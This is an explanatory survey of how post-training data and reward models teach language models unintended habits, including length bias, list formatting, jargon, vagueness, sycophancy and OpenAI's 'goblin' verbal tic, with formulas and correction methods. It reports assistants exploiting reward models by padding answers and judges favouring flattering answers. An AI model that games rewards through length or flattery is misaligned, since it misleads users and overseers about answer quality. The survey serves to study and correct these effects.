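# Unintended Effects of Post-Training Data: Length, Style, Facts, Citations, Tool Traces, Safety Examples and Scale

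## How post-training data can teach what nobody intended

Pretraining teaches a language model to predict the next token (a word or part of one) in a large body of web text. Post-training then turns this model, which only continues text, into an assistant that answers questions and follows instructions. It uses a smaller, more deliberately chosen set of data: example answers, pairs of answers with the better one labelled, and tasks whose results a program can check. Developers collect this data to teach the model particular things, such as giving helpful advice, doing arithmetic correctly or refusing dangerous requests. But an example answer also has a length, a layout, a tone and an author, and training acts on the whole text. If the good answers developers collect are also long or full of bullet points, the model may pick up those habits too.

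### One prompt through the stages

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives two answers to the question "How can I improve my sleep quality?" One is a single sentence that recommends keeping a regular bedtime, avoiding late caffeine and making the bedroom quiet and dark. The other has headings, a numbered list for tonight, a bulleted list for every day, a rule of thumb and a suggestion to see a clinician if the trouble persists.

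A base model, which has only been through pretraining, may give neither. Lambert notes that a base model asked for the capital of France may continue with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy, because questions in ordinary text often appear in lists. It could likewise follow the sleep question with more questions about sleep.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes first. Developers show the model the question followed by a finished answer and adjust its weights so that this answer becomes more probable. For a prompt $x$ and an answer made of tokens $y_1, y_2, \dots$, training lowers the loss

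$$L_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_t \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}),$$

where $\pi$ is the probability that the model gives to each token after everything before it. The sum usually leaves out the tokens of the prompt, so the model learns from the answers alone. If the example is the list-heavy answer, the symbol that opens a heading counts in the sum just as the advice about caffeine does. Lambert puts OpenAI's InstructGPT recipe of 2022 at about 10,000 such examples, mostly by human writers. Tülu 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, used about a million, and other models, among them GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, wrote most of them.

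The next type of data is the preference pair. A person or a judging model sees two answers to the sleep question and marks one as chosen and the other as rejected. If the list-heavy answer wins, the label does not record whether it was chosen for its extra tips, its mention of a clinician, its headings or its length.

A reward model turns many such labels into a score. It is a language model with a new final layer that outputs one number, $r(x,y)$, for an answer. The link between scores and labels is the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952 for ranking things by pairwise contests. Each item $i$ has a hidden strength $p_i > 0$, and the probability that a judge prefers $i$ to $j$ is

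$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{p_i}{p_i + p_j} = \sigma(r_i - r_j), \qquad p_i = e^{r_i}, \quad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Only the difference in scores matters. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of one point gives 73%. Training the reward model lowers $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$ over all pairs, which raises the chosen answer's score relative to the rejected one's.

In reinforcement learning the assistant writes its own answers to the sleep question, the reward model scores them, and an update makes the tokens of high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the model near its starting point. *Intelligently Weighting Multiple Reference Models for Direct Preference Optimization of LLMs* (2025) writes the combined reward as

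$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)},$$

with $\rho$ for the model before this stage and $\beta$ for the strength of the penalty.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) aims at the same goal without a separate reward model. It trains on the pairs themselves, with the loss

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_c \mid x)}{\rho(y_c \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_r \mid x)}{\rho(y_r \mid x)}\right]\right),$$

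where $y_c$ is the chosen answer and $y_r$ the rejected one. The loss falls whenever the gap between the two widens. Lambert points out that in practice both probabilities often drop, the rejected one further, and that the lost probability may go to answers that appear nowhere in the data. That is an odd property for a method meant to teach by example, and nobody knows its exact effect.

Many recipes end with reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards, where a program checks the result, typically in mathematics or code. The sleep question would not appear in this stage because it has no result a program can check.

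### Regression on the features of answers

The Bradley-Terry model also lets a researcher ask which features go with winning. The trick is to add measured differences between the two answers to the formula:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\Big(\beta_A - \beta_B + \sum_f \gamma_f\, \Delta f\Big).$$

Here $\beta_A$ and $\beta_B$ are the strengths of the models that wrote the answers (unrelated to the penalty above), and $\Delta f$ is how much more of feature $f$, such as tokens, list items or citations, answer A has than answer B. This is logistic regression, which is older than language models. *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (2012), a statistical review, describes its use on pairs of sounds to find out whether roughness or sharpness made a sound unpleasant.

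A coefficient $\gamma_f$ is a change in log-odds, so raising feature $f$ by one unit while holding the rest of the formula fixed multiplies the odds that A wins by $e^{\gamma_f}$. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, fitted such a model to 137,113 votes on Compar:IA, a French government site where visitors compare two anonymous answers. With the other formatting features included in the model, one standard deviation more bold text was associated with 19% higher odds of winning. For two otherwise equal answers, that moves the chance from 50% to about 54%.

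In *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, a study of a similar site, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang divided the difference in length by the sum of the two lengths, so 20 tokens against 40 counts as a large gap and 500 against 520 as almost none. Zilinskas and colleagues standardised the plain difference, so the size of their coefficients can't be compared directly with those of Li and colleagues.

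"Everything else" needs even more care, because it covers only what the researcher has measured and included in the regression. In the French votes, lists went with 16.8% higher odds when they were the only feature included. Adding bold, headers, emoji and code blocks reduced the figure to 6.6%. Also adding length and measures of language, on a slightly smaller set of the same kind of votes, reduced it to 1.7%, which was no longer distinguishable from zero. The figure fell because the answers with lists also tended to be long, use bold and have many sections. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) include the number of citations in the same kind of regression and call their analysis purely correlational.

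Coefficients also depend on the voters, prompts and models involved. *RSI Arena* (2026) reports a length coefficient of 0.169, with an interval that includes zero, from one stage of its voting and 0.394 from another. Chatbot Arena's length coefficient in 2024 was 0.249.

### Copying, labels and cues

The simplest way for a model to pick up a property nobody chose is to copy it from the examples, which requires no label. The SFT loss is lowest when the model produces each feature as often as the examples do. If four in five example answers to advice questions open with a heading, a model that fits the data perfectly does the same four times in five. Tülu 3 sometimes gives literary replies to plain requests, and *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) connects these replies to fine-tuning examples that also answer plain requests in a literary style.

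Preference labels can also teach a model something nobody intended. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) examined 2,500 pairs of answers from Skywork, a public collection used to train several open reward models. When only one answer in a pair had list-style formatting, annotators had chosen it 65.5% of the time, though nobody had told them to prefer lists.

A short calculation shows how much training can amplify such a preference. Suppose a reward model's score depends only on whether an answer contains a list. On pairs where only one answer has a list, its loss is lowest when it scores that answer higher by $\ln(0.655/0.345) \approx 0.64$. Reinforcement learning with the penalty above has a known optimum, in which each answer's old probability is multiplied by a factor proportional to $e^{r/\beta}$. Suppose half of the assistant's answers had lists before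 training. With $\beta = 1$, 65.5% have lists afterwards, which matches the rate at which the labels favored them. With $\beta = 0.1$, the odds of a list are multiplied by about 600, and nearly every answer has one. Real reward models' scores depend on much more than lists, and real training stops short of the optimum, so these numbers are only an illustration. Still, a two-to-one preference in the labels can become an almost universal habit in the model, depending largely on the strength of the penalty.

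In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) planted properties of this sort on purpose. In one of their nine data sets, chosen answers to questions about a passage contained an irrelevant date and rejected answers did not. The pattern covered either 10% or 90% of the data. The team trained 162 models, using three sizes of Llama on each version with SFT, DPO and KTO, a relative of DPO. Going from 10% to 90% lowered accuracy in some settings, barely changed it in others and occasionally raised it. DPO and KTO did better in arithmetic, while SFT did better on several of the passage tasks, scoring roughly 0.40 to 0.48 against 0.30 to 0.34. However, the team measured accuracy on the task, so a model that added needless dates to correct answers could have scored just as well.

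A feature of the prompt can also become the cue for a behaviour that the developers wanted only in other contexts. Developers assemble a post-training mixture from slices, each with its own aim, and the examples in a slice show a behaviour without showing where it should stop. Murray and colleagues found that Tülu 3 sometimes wrote unrequested code when a prompt used formal vocabulary, which in its training data came mostly from coding problems. The same could happen with the sleep question. If nearly all health questions in a mixture were in a safety slice whose answers only send the reader to a doctor, a mention of insomnia might be enough to trigger that reply.

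It matters which of these is happening because each requires a different check of the data. Copying can be detected by counting how often a feature appears in the example answers. A correlation with the label shows up only when chosen answers are compared with rejected ones. If both contain lists equally often, list formatting by itself gives the reward model nothing to learn from, but a developer who then fine-tunes on the chosen answers will still teach lists. Neither of these counts reveals a cue, which requires a table showing how often each feature of the answers occurs with each feature of the prompts.

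### Confounds within a data set and between data sets

A confound is a property that varies together with the one under study, so an observer cannot tell which one caused an effect. In the sleep pair, the chosen answer is longer, more structured and fuller of advice. Thousands of pairs help only if these properties sometimes occur separately, as in a short answer with a list or a long one in plain prose. Regression relies on those cases to estimate the effect of each property, and its estimates are unstable when such cases are rare.

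The model that wrote an answer can also be a confound. Lambert reports that the preference data for two open models, Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, took chosen answers from Qwen 3 32B and rejected ones from the far smaller Qwen 3 0.6B. This pairing was deliberate, based on the theory that the contrast between two answers teaches more than their absolute quality. As a result, every habit that distinguishes the large model from the small one, whether sound reasoning or a favourite phrase, also distinguishes the chosen answers from the rejected ones. Adding a term for the model to the formula cannot separate these effects, because the model and the label coincide in every such pair. Such a term can help when the models vary, as in the French votes, where 116 models met in many combinations. There, bold text was associated with 29.1% higher odds of winning without the term, and 11.0% higher odds with it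 in the fullest version of the formula.

Bharadwaj and colleagues used a language model to create the missing cases. The model rewrote an answer to strengthen one feature, such as jargon, then rewrote the result to reverse that change. These two rewrites form a pair. Both carry the marks of rewriting, so to the extent that the method works, they differ only in jargon.

Comparing whole data sets raises a separate problem, because they can differ in several ways that would each explain the same result. Suppose a team trains one copy of a base model on set A and another on set B. Set A has more safety examples, and its answers are shorter and were written by a different model. After training, the model trained on A declines more harmless requests. The safety examples may have taught it to do so. But refusals are also short, so a model that has learned to be brief may refuse more often. Or the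 model that wrote set A's answers may have been cautious, and the trained model copied that caution.

Three properties, each in A's version or B's, make eight possible data sets, and the team has trained on only two. It has observed one gap, to which at least three unknown effects contribute, or more if the properties interact. More test questions and repeated training runs would measure the gap more precisely but wouldn't show how much each property contributed. To learn what the safety examples did, the team has to retrain on A with only those examples changed, which is called ablation. Deleting them would also shrink the data set and probably shift its average answer length, so the team has to choose the change carefully.

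Published comparisons often change more than one property of the post-training recipe at once. Lambert mentions OLMoE Instruct, a small open model whose average on popular benchmarks rose from 35 to 48 when its developers released a second version that changed little besides the post-training. The 13-point gain is good evidence that post-training matters, but it doesn't show which property of the new recipe caused the improvement.

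### When the property is part of the quality

A property that nobody chose to teach can still go along with a better answer. The longer answer about sleep is longer partly because it contains more advice, some of it useful. Li and colleagues give the example of a reasoning question, where a worked explanation makes an answer both longer and better. Counting citations treats a link that supports a claim and lets the reader check it the same as a link to an irrelevant page, which only makes the answer look scholarly. When Arena, the organisation behind Chatbot Arena, later adjusted for tone, it likewise cautioned that cheerful answers may also tend to be better ones.

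Shuieh and colleagues call a feature spurious when it correlates with correctness in the training data without causing it. By that definition, length is spurious in some pairs but not in others. Voters' preferences also depend on the question. In the Search Arena votes, the length coefficient for simple factual lookups was less than half of the overall one, which suggests that voters don't simply prefer longer text regardless of the question. Bharadwaj and colleagues asked people to judge the rewritten pairs and found that reward models disagreed with the human majority in more than half of the cases for jargon and for vagueness, but in only about 15% for list structure. People largely shared the models' preference for lists, at least on the hundred questions tested.

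Zilinskas and colleagues tested whether correcting a ranking for formatting makes it agree better with capability benchmarks that involve no voting, as it should if formatting is merely a distraction. The corrected ranking agreed slightly less well on all seven benchmarks they could use, though every difference was within the range of chance. They conclude that they cannot tell from their data whether formatting is a source of bias or a real sign of quality, and that finding out requires an experiment that varies the presentation while keeping the content fixed.

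## Response length

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) found that always choosing the longer answer would predict the label 55.7%, 59.6% and 63.1% of the time in three public preference data sets, modestly better than the 50% expected by chance. Yet after reinforcement learning against reward models trained on these labels, the assistants' answers became between 27% and 130% longer.

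### From a small surplus to a long-winded model

The labels favor longer answers only slightly, but the preference grows when a reward model learns from them. Among sets of eight answers to the same question, the reward model for one of the data sets, WebGPT, gave scores that correlated with length at 0.72, although length predicts WebGPT's labels little better than chance. The correlation can be high anyway because it measures only how closely the scores follow length, regardless of whether longer answers are better. Singhal and colleagues tracked the gap between the reward model's scores for the two answers in each pair over several passes through the data. For most pairs the gap stayed near zero, so the model had learned little from them. Where the gap was wide, the longer answer usually scored higher, and in the overwhelming majority of confident mistakes, annotators had chosen the shorter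 one. A weak cue can end up dominating the score because length is easier to learn than what makes advice good.

Reinforcement learning then pushes on whatever the reward model scores highly. Suppose the reward includes a small bonus of $a$ points per token, and the assistant's answers have lengths that are roughly normal, with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$. At the optimum described earlier, training multiplies the probability of an answer with $n$ tokens by a factor proportional to $e^{an/\beta}$, and the mean length becomes

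$$\mu' = \mu + \frac{a s^2}{\beta}.$$

If answers have a mean length of $\mu = 100$ tokens, a standard deviation of $s = 40$ tokens and a reward bonus of $a = 0.003$ points per token, an answer 40 tokens longer than another scores 0.12 points higher and wins 53% of comparisons. With $\beta = 0.04$, the penalty strength that Singhal and colleagues used, the mean rises by 120 tokens to 220. The bonus and the spread are invented for illustration, and the formula ignores everything else in the reward, but it explains how such a slight preference can double the length of answers. Length can keep growing until it hits a technical limit, unlike a feature that is either present or absent, such as a list.

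The table below gives the results for the three data sets. The last column comes from sorting answers into 20-token length bins and comparing rewards before and after training within each bin.

| Data set | Longer answer chosen | Correlation of reward with length | Mean tokens, before and after | Share of reward gain not due to length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT (questions, human labels) | 55.7% | 0.72 | 100, 230 | 2% |
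| Stack (technical questions, upvotes) | 59.6% | 0.55 | 203, 257 | 53% |
| RLCD (dialogue, synthetic labels) | 63.1% | 0.67 | 59, 94 | 27% |

WebGPT had the smallest surplus of long answers but the largest growth in length, so a developer can't predict the growth from the surplus. Answers to the Stack questions were already close to the length limit before training, so they had less room to grow.

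Singhal and colleagues also threw the reward model away and rewarded length alone, with

$$R^*(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{|y|}{L} - 1\right|,$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the answer and $L$ a target length. Against the model before reinforcement learning, the resulting WebGPT model won 56% of comparisons, and the one trained on the learned reward won 58%. For RLCD the figures were 64% and 63%. Language models did the judging, and they may favour length themselves. That can't be the whole explanation, though. Simply picking the longest of eight answers from the original model gave longer WebGPT answers (141 tokens against 118) and won only 48%. The team's guess is that the penalty for straying from the starting model ruled out padding and repetition, so the model had to lengthen its answers with description.

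Averaging several reward models could reduce length bias if their errors differ. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Helping or Herding?* with groups of five reward models, each built on a separately pretrained model. In the data for a Reddit summarisation task, the preferred summaries were slightly longer than the rejected ones. After reinforcement learning, summaries doubled in length, even when the reward was the average of the five models. All five made the same mistake, probably because reinforcement learning drives answers far from the training data, where the models extrapolate in the same direction. When the team instead rewarded agreement with the source text, summaries became shorter and dropped numbers, because a summary with fewer claims has fewer chances to be wrong.

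DPO also lengthens answers, though not always. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, found that answers from three sizes of Tülu 2, an earlier open model in the Tülu series, were 39% to 45% longer after DPO. Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, reproduced the effect on WebGPT, where answers grew from 198 to 261 tokens, but did not see it in preliminary experiments with some other combinations of model and data.

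### Length as information

Calling all this a bias assumes that length has nothing to do with quality, and Hu and colleagues dispute that. They split the quality of an answer $z$ to an instruction $x$ into two parts,

$$Q(z \mid x) \propto D(z \mid x) + H(z \mid x).$$

$D$ is desirability, which covers correctness, consistency and the absence of toxic language, and does not depend on length. $H$ is information mass, the amount of information in the answer, measured by conditional entropy. On this account, length affects preferences mainly because longer answers usually contain more information.

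Their tests used AlpacaEval, a set of 805 instructions on which a judging model compares each answer with one from GPT-4. To vary desirability, they kept information roughly constant and prompted GPT-4 to be illogical, toxic or biased, or to fill its answer with broad, unrelated detail. With each of these prompts, GPT-4 won well under 50% of comparisons against its ordinary answers. Pasting the same answer three times, which tripled the length without adding information, also lost. To vary information, they asked for concise or detailed answers. The concise answers won 16% of comparisons and the detailed ones 66%. When people voted on the same material, the concise answers won 11% and the detailed ones 62%.

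The pasted answers are the best evidence because they separate length from information, which ordinary text doesn't do. The other evidence is less conclusive, because asking for detail changes an answer's content as well as its length, and a measure of information that rises steadily with word count is hard to distinguish from word count. Still, the human votes make it hard to attribute the preference for longer answers to judging models alone.

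Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, take the opposite position and class length among the features that don't cause true reward. Their example is a mathematics solution whose score changes with its length even though its quality doesn't. They are clearly right about that case, and it doesn't contradict Hu and colleagues, whose instructions were mostly open-ended.

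### Two correct answers

Suppose four train tickets cost £12 each and a group discount takes off 25%. A short correct answer is that 4 × £12 = £48, and 25% off leaves £36. A longer, equally correct answer explains why a 25% discount leaves 75% of the price, checks the total using the discounted price of £9 per ticket, and restates the question. The restatement is padding. The check adds information that a pupil may want but someone buying the tickets doesn't need.

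Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, built sets of answers like these from GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. Their concise correct answers averaged 171 words, the verbose correct ones 477 and a set of wrong answers 184. Imagine a reward model that gives one point for a correct answer and $b$ points per hundred words. The Bradley-Terry formula turns its scores into these probabilities of winning:

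| Comparison | $b = 0.3$ | $b = 0$ | $b = -0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbose correct beats concise correct | 71% | 50% | 18% |
| Concise correct beats wrong | 72% | 73% | 74% |
| Verbose correct beats wrong | 87% | 73% | 39% |

The middle row barely changes because the concise and the wrong answers are about the same length. A test that used answers of similar length would therefore miss both problems. With $b = -0.5$, the reward model ranks a wrong answer above a correct one only because the correct one has more words.

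### Corrections

The simplest correction changes the data. Singhal and colleagues sorted pairs by how much longer the chosen answer was than the rejected one, in steps of ten tokens, and discarded pairs until every surplus had an equal deficit:

$$N(+d) = N(-d) \quad \text{for every difference } d.$$

Balancing the lengths of the responses in the reward model's training pairs lowered the correlation between reward and length from 0.55 to −0.09 on Stack. The assistant trained on the new reward wrote 148 tokens on average, fewer than before reinforcement learning, and was preferred in 57% of comparisons with the one trained the standard way. On WebGPT, balancing cut the reward model's accuracy from 61.5% to 52.6%, hardly better than guessing. On RLCD, the correlation stayed at 0.62. When the length differences are symmetric, length doesn't predict preference over the whole data set, but a reward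 model can still learn to rely on length from the pairs that are easiest to learn.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences*, use a softer version. If $f^+$ is the share of pairs whose chosen answer is at least as long as the rejected one and $f^-$ the rest, they sample the first group at the rate

$$\hat f^+ = \frac{e^{f^+/\tau}}{e^{f^+/\tau} + e^{f^-/\tau}}.$$

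With $\tau = 1$, a split of 60 to 40 becomes 55 to 45, but values of $\tau$ below about 0.5 make the imbalance worse. The method also ignores the size of the length differences, so a few very long chosen answers can outweigh many slightly short ones.

Zhang and colleagues add a penalty inside the reward model's loss as well. With $y_c$ and $y_r$ as before and $\lambda$ for the strength of the penalty, it is

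$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r) - \lambda(|y_c| - |y_r|)\big),$$

and they subtract the same length term again when they use the scores. The algebra raises a doubt about this. A reward model flexible enough to fit any scores can lower the loss by adding $\lambda$ points per token to $r$, and the later subtraction then removes exactly what training added. The result is the same as with no penalty. It can help only to the extent that the model fails to learn this adjustment, for instance because it is small or trains briefly.

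Length-regularized DPO, which Park and colleagues proposed in 2024, avoids that problem. The idea is to subtract $\alpha|y|$ from the reward before solving for the best model. Working backwards from the solution adds one term to the DPO loss,

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(\beta G + \alpha(|y_c| - |y_r|)\big),$$

where $G$ is the difference between the two log-ratios in the original loss.

If the chosen answer is longer, the last term already lowers the loss, so making that answer more likely reduces the loss by less than it would if the answer were shorter. The term is used only in training, so nothing cancels its effect when the assistant writes its answers.

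Developers can also penalize length during reinforcement learning. Singhal and colleagues added $(1 - |y|/N)\,\sigma_R$ to each reward, where $|y|$ is the answer's length, $N$ is a maximum length and $\sigma_R$ is the typical spread of the rewards. Training failed on WebGPT and Stack. On RLCD, answers shrank from 94 to 72 tokens, and the model won only 44% of comparisons with the standard model.

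Later methods try to learn how length affects reward. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (Huang, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) corrects the scores of a finished reward model. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues) criticizes many earlier corrections for assuming a linear relation between length and reward, and fits a curve instead. *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens* (Kim, Oh and Lee) changes the data, generating pairs that separate the quality of the content from its wordiness.

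Evaluation needs its own correction, or else a longer-winded model will appear to have improved. A length-controlled win rate starts with a regression like the one in the previous section, in which

$$P(m \succ b \mid x) = \sigma\big(\theta + \phi\, g(\Delta) + \delta_x\big).$$

Here $\theta$ is the advantage of model $m$ over the baseline $b$, $\delta_x$ is an adjustment for the instruction, and $g(\Delta)$ is a function of the length difference and equals zero when the lengths match. The length-controlled rate is the average of $\sigma(\theta + \delta_x)$ over all instructions, which is the predicted win rate if both models wrote equally long answers.

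Hu and colleagues call the corrected win rate unreliable because it was 35% for GPT-4's concise answers, while the win rate from human votes was 11%. This comparison is somewhat unfair, because the corrected rate is meant to predict votes between answers of equal length, and the answers people voted on differed in length. Hu and colleagues also collected votes after matching each answer with a GPT-4 answer from the same 200-word band. In those votes, the concise answers had a win rate of 30%, much closer to 35%. For answers to a prompt written to raise quality, the corrected rate was 49% and the matched human rate was 59%, so a real error remains.

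On ordinary AlpacaEval, DPO raised Tülu 2's win rate by 4.7 to 8.3 points, depending on the size of the model. Most of that gain remained when lengths were matched, at 3.2 to 7.0 points.

### The cost of removing length

Bu and colleagues asked what these corrections do on questions that call for a long answer. They divided WebGPT pairs into length-sensitive and length-neutral ones and counted how often four reward models ranked the two answers wrongly. One was a standard model and one learned from balanced data. ODIN, the third, has separate outputs for quality and for length and discards the second. The fourth was their own, which keeps both outputs and lets the prompt decide how much length should count:

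$$r(x,y) = q(x,y) + w(x)\,\ell(x,y),$$

with $q$ for quality, $\ell$ for length and $w$ for the weight that the model predicts from the prompt.

| Reward model | Failures, length-sensitive | Failures, length-neutral | Overall accuracy | Tokens per answer after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 19.5% | 64.2% | 62.2% | 261 |
| Balanced data | 44.3% | 37.2% | 59.1% | 125 |
| ODIN | 45.1% | 39.1% | 57.9% | 206 |
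| Prompt-dependent weight | 30.5% | 46.6% | 63.2% | 228 |

Both older corrections more than doubled the failures on length-sensitive pairs, and overall accuracy fell by three to four points. The rise in failures is partly a result of how the test was built. Bu and colleagues sorted the pairs by comparing the lengths of the chosen and rejected answers, without asking users how long an answer they wanted. Any reward model that stops favoring longer answers will misjudge some pairs in which the longer answer was chosen, including those it used to get right by luck. The drop in overall accuracy is better evidence that the corrections removed something useful, but it is far smaller than the rise in failures suggests.

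The trained assistants show the same pattern. With GPT-4o as the judge, the assistant trained on balanced data won 25% of comparisons with the standard assistant and lost 45%. The prompt-dependent version won 37% and lost 28%. Its answers were shorter than the standard assistant's, so a bias toward longer answers can't explain its lead.

Fein and colleagues found in 2026 that some reward models have overcorrected for length bias and now favour short answers. They gave five reward models the comparisons in the second and third rows of the table of mathematics answers above. For all five, the length of the correct answer significantly changed how often it beat the wrong one. An older model based on DeBERTa performed at chance when the answers had similar lengths, but it picked the correct answer at a high rate when that answer was verbose. Several newer models, whose developers had curated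 the training data to remove the preference for long answers, sometimes ranked a short wrong answer above a long correct one. A developer who assumes that every reward model favours long answers and adds a length penalty would make these newer models worse.

Fein and colleagues could shrink the gap in both directions without retraining. They averaged the reward model's internal activations over verbose correct answers, subtracted the average over concise ones, and scaled the difference to a direction $p$ of length one. Removing that direction from an activation $h$,

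$$h' = h - (p^\top h)\,p,$$

reduced the effect of length while leaving accuracy on concise answers intact. The test covered answers whose correctness is fixed, where length ought not to matter. It says less about advice or explanation, where some of the information in that direction may be worth keeping.

Successfully correcting length can also shift the training pressure to another feature. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) found that a length penalty made a model's answers shorter but more overconfident.

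### Length in example answers

Supervised fine-tuning sets a model's default length directly. Each example answer ends with an end marker, and if the loss counts that marker like any other token, the model learns when to stop. It copies the spread of lengths for each kind of prompt, so its default length varies with the kind of prompt. Singhal and colleagues started from the same public fine-tuned model for two of their data sets, and its answers averaged 100 tokens on WebGPT's questions and 59 on RLCD's conversations.

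Unlike preference training, fine-tuning copies lengths without exaggerating them, so a model fine-tuned on answers that average 110 tokens should write about 110. But long examples weigh more than short ones, because the loss is summed over tokens. If one slice of the data makes up a tenth of the examples and its answers are three times as long as the others, it supplies a quarter of the tokens the model learns from.

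The effect on scores is harder to determine. *Long Is More for Alignment* (2024) recommends fine-tuning on long example answers as a simple baseline that is difficult to beat, and Hu and colleagues cite it among the studies that link length to win rate. In their own tests, prompting GPT-4 for detail instead of brevity changed its win rate by 50 points without any training, so a higher win rate may not reflect better ability. Two fine-tuned models could differ just as widely on AlpacaEval because their training examples differed in length, even if neither knew more. To separate the effect of length from ability, a developer could write the same answers at two lengths, train a model on each version, and compare the models on both win rates and questions with fixed correct answers.

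### What to measure

Lengths should be counted in tokens, with the tokenizer named, because the loss is summed over tokens and the per-token penalties apply to them. Published figures use different units. Singhal and colleagues counted tokens, Eisenstein and colleagues counted characters, and Hu and colleagues mostly counted words.

Length has to be counted separately for chosen and rejected answers, and the averages are not enough. A few very long chosen answers can raise the mean even when the shorter answer is usually chosen. The share of pairs in which the longer answer was chosen, broken down by how much longer it was, would reveal this. Example answers have no rejected counterpart, so the measure for them is the spread of lengths in each slice of the data.

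Length also has to be checked and balanced separately for each type of prompt. Suppose the longer answer wins 70% of pairs that ask for an explanation and 30% of pairs that ask for a single fact, and the data contains equally many of both. The longer answer then wins half the time overall, so the data looks balanced, and a balancing procedure that ignores prompt type may leave it almost unchanged. A reward model may learn a sensible rule from these pairs if it can tell the two types of prompt apart. Otherwise, it may learn nothing about length or pick up whichever pattern is easier to fit.

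## Style, format and verbal habits

Recognising flattery or jargon takes more judgement than measuring length, and such habits tend to appear in the same answers. Bharadwaj and colleagues studied length together with four features of style: list structure, technical jargon, sycophancy (flattering the user or agreeing too readily) and vagueness (making many general claims where a few specific ones would be better). In one of their examples, the plain answer is that exercise helps keep blood pressure healthy, and the jargon version uses the term "hemodynamic homeostasis".

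### What reward models like and people don't

The team tested each feature on 100 questions, using the paired rewrites described earlier. Four open reward models, three commercial models acting as judges, and human voters chose between the two versions, with three human votes per pair. The models chose the list version 89.5% of the time and the wordier version 60.1% of the time. Overall, the reward models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases. The commercial judges chose sycophantic answers roughly 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose them about half the time.

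The reward models' preference for jargon may come from the Skywork training pairs. When only one answer used jargon, annotators had chosen it 54.4% of the time, compared with 65.5% for lists. Yet, as noted earlier, the reward models disagreed with people far more often about jargon than about lists. Across the five features, having more of a feature correlated at +0.36 with a reward model's choices and at −0.12 with people's choices on the same rewritten pairs. This resembles how reward models exaggerate a slight surplus of long answers, although a correlation can't prove that the surplus caused the preference.

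To repair the reward models, the team looked for training pairs in which neither answer showed the feature. GPT-4o rewrote the rejected answer to include it, and the original chosen answer stayed the winner, so the feature appears only in the losing answer of each added pair. After fine-tuning on this data, disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, barely changed. Disagreement fell by 22.8 points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. The added pairs teach a model to score the feature lower, which helps only if the model favored it too much to begin with. These reward models already favored lists about as much as people did, and sycophancy less.

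Every model that writes training answers has its own stylistic habits, beyond the five named features. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) compares DPO on answer pairs written by the same two models with DPO on pairs from a more varied mix of models. The prompts and the quality gap between chosen and rejected answers were the same in both, but the rate at which the trained model ranked the chosen answer first differed by about 27%. This suggests that the model ranked answers partly by their writers' habits.

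### The goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) attributes a verbal habit to one reward. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that ChatGPT had become overfamiliar, and OpenAI checked for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" asked colleagues to include those words in the check. The frequency of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch and that of "gremlin" by 52%, which didn't seem alarming at the time.

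The creatures appeared more often with GPT-5.4. A second analysis found them concentrated among users who had selected "Nerdy", an optional personality whose instructions asked for a playful, enthusiastic mentor. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, about 78 times as many per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

The instructions could explain some of this, but not why the habit kept growing from release to release. OpenAI therefore compared answers generated during reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same problems that didn't. In 76.2% of the data sets OpenAI examined, the reward designed to encourage the Nerdy style scored the answers containing those words higher. Nobody had meant to reward mentions of goblins, which were just one way for an answer to be playful.

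OpenAI applied that reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but mentions rose by nearly the same proportion with and without them. The model uses the same weights in both cases, so making a word more likely in one context can make it more likely in others unless something in training teaches the difference. Reusing the model's answers as training data could then spread the habit, because a model trained on them copies the words. OpenAI searched GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data and found many examples with goblins and gremlins. Further checks turned up raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons and frogs, though most of the mentions of frogs were legitimate.

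OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and GPT-5.4's mentions of goblins and gremlins dropped. OpenAI also removed the reward and filtered out training data that contained creature words, but GPT-5.5 was already in training by then. It never had the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 did, and OpenAI added an instruction against them to Codex, its coding agent.

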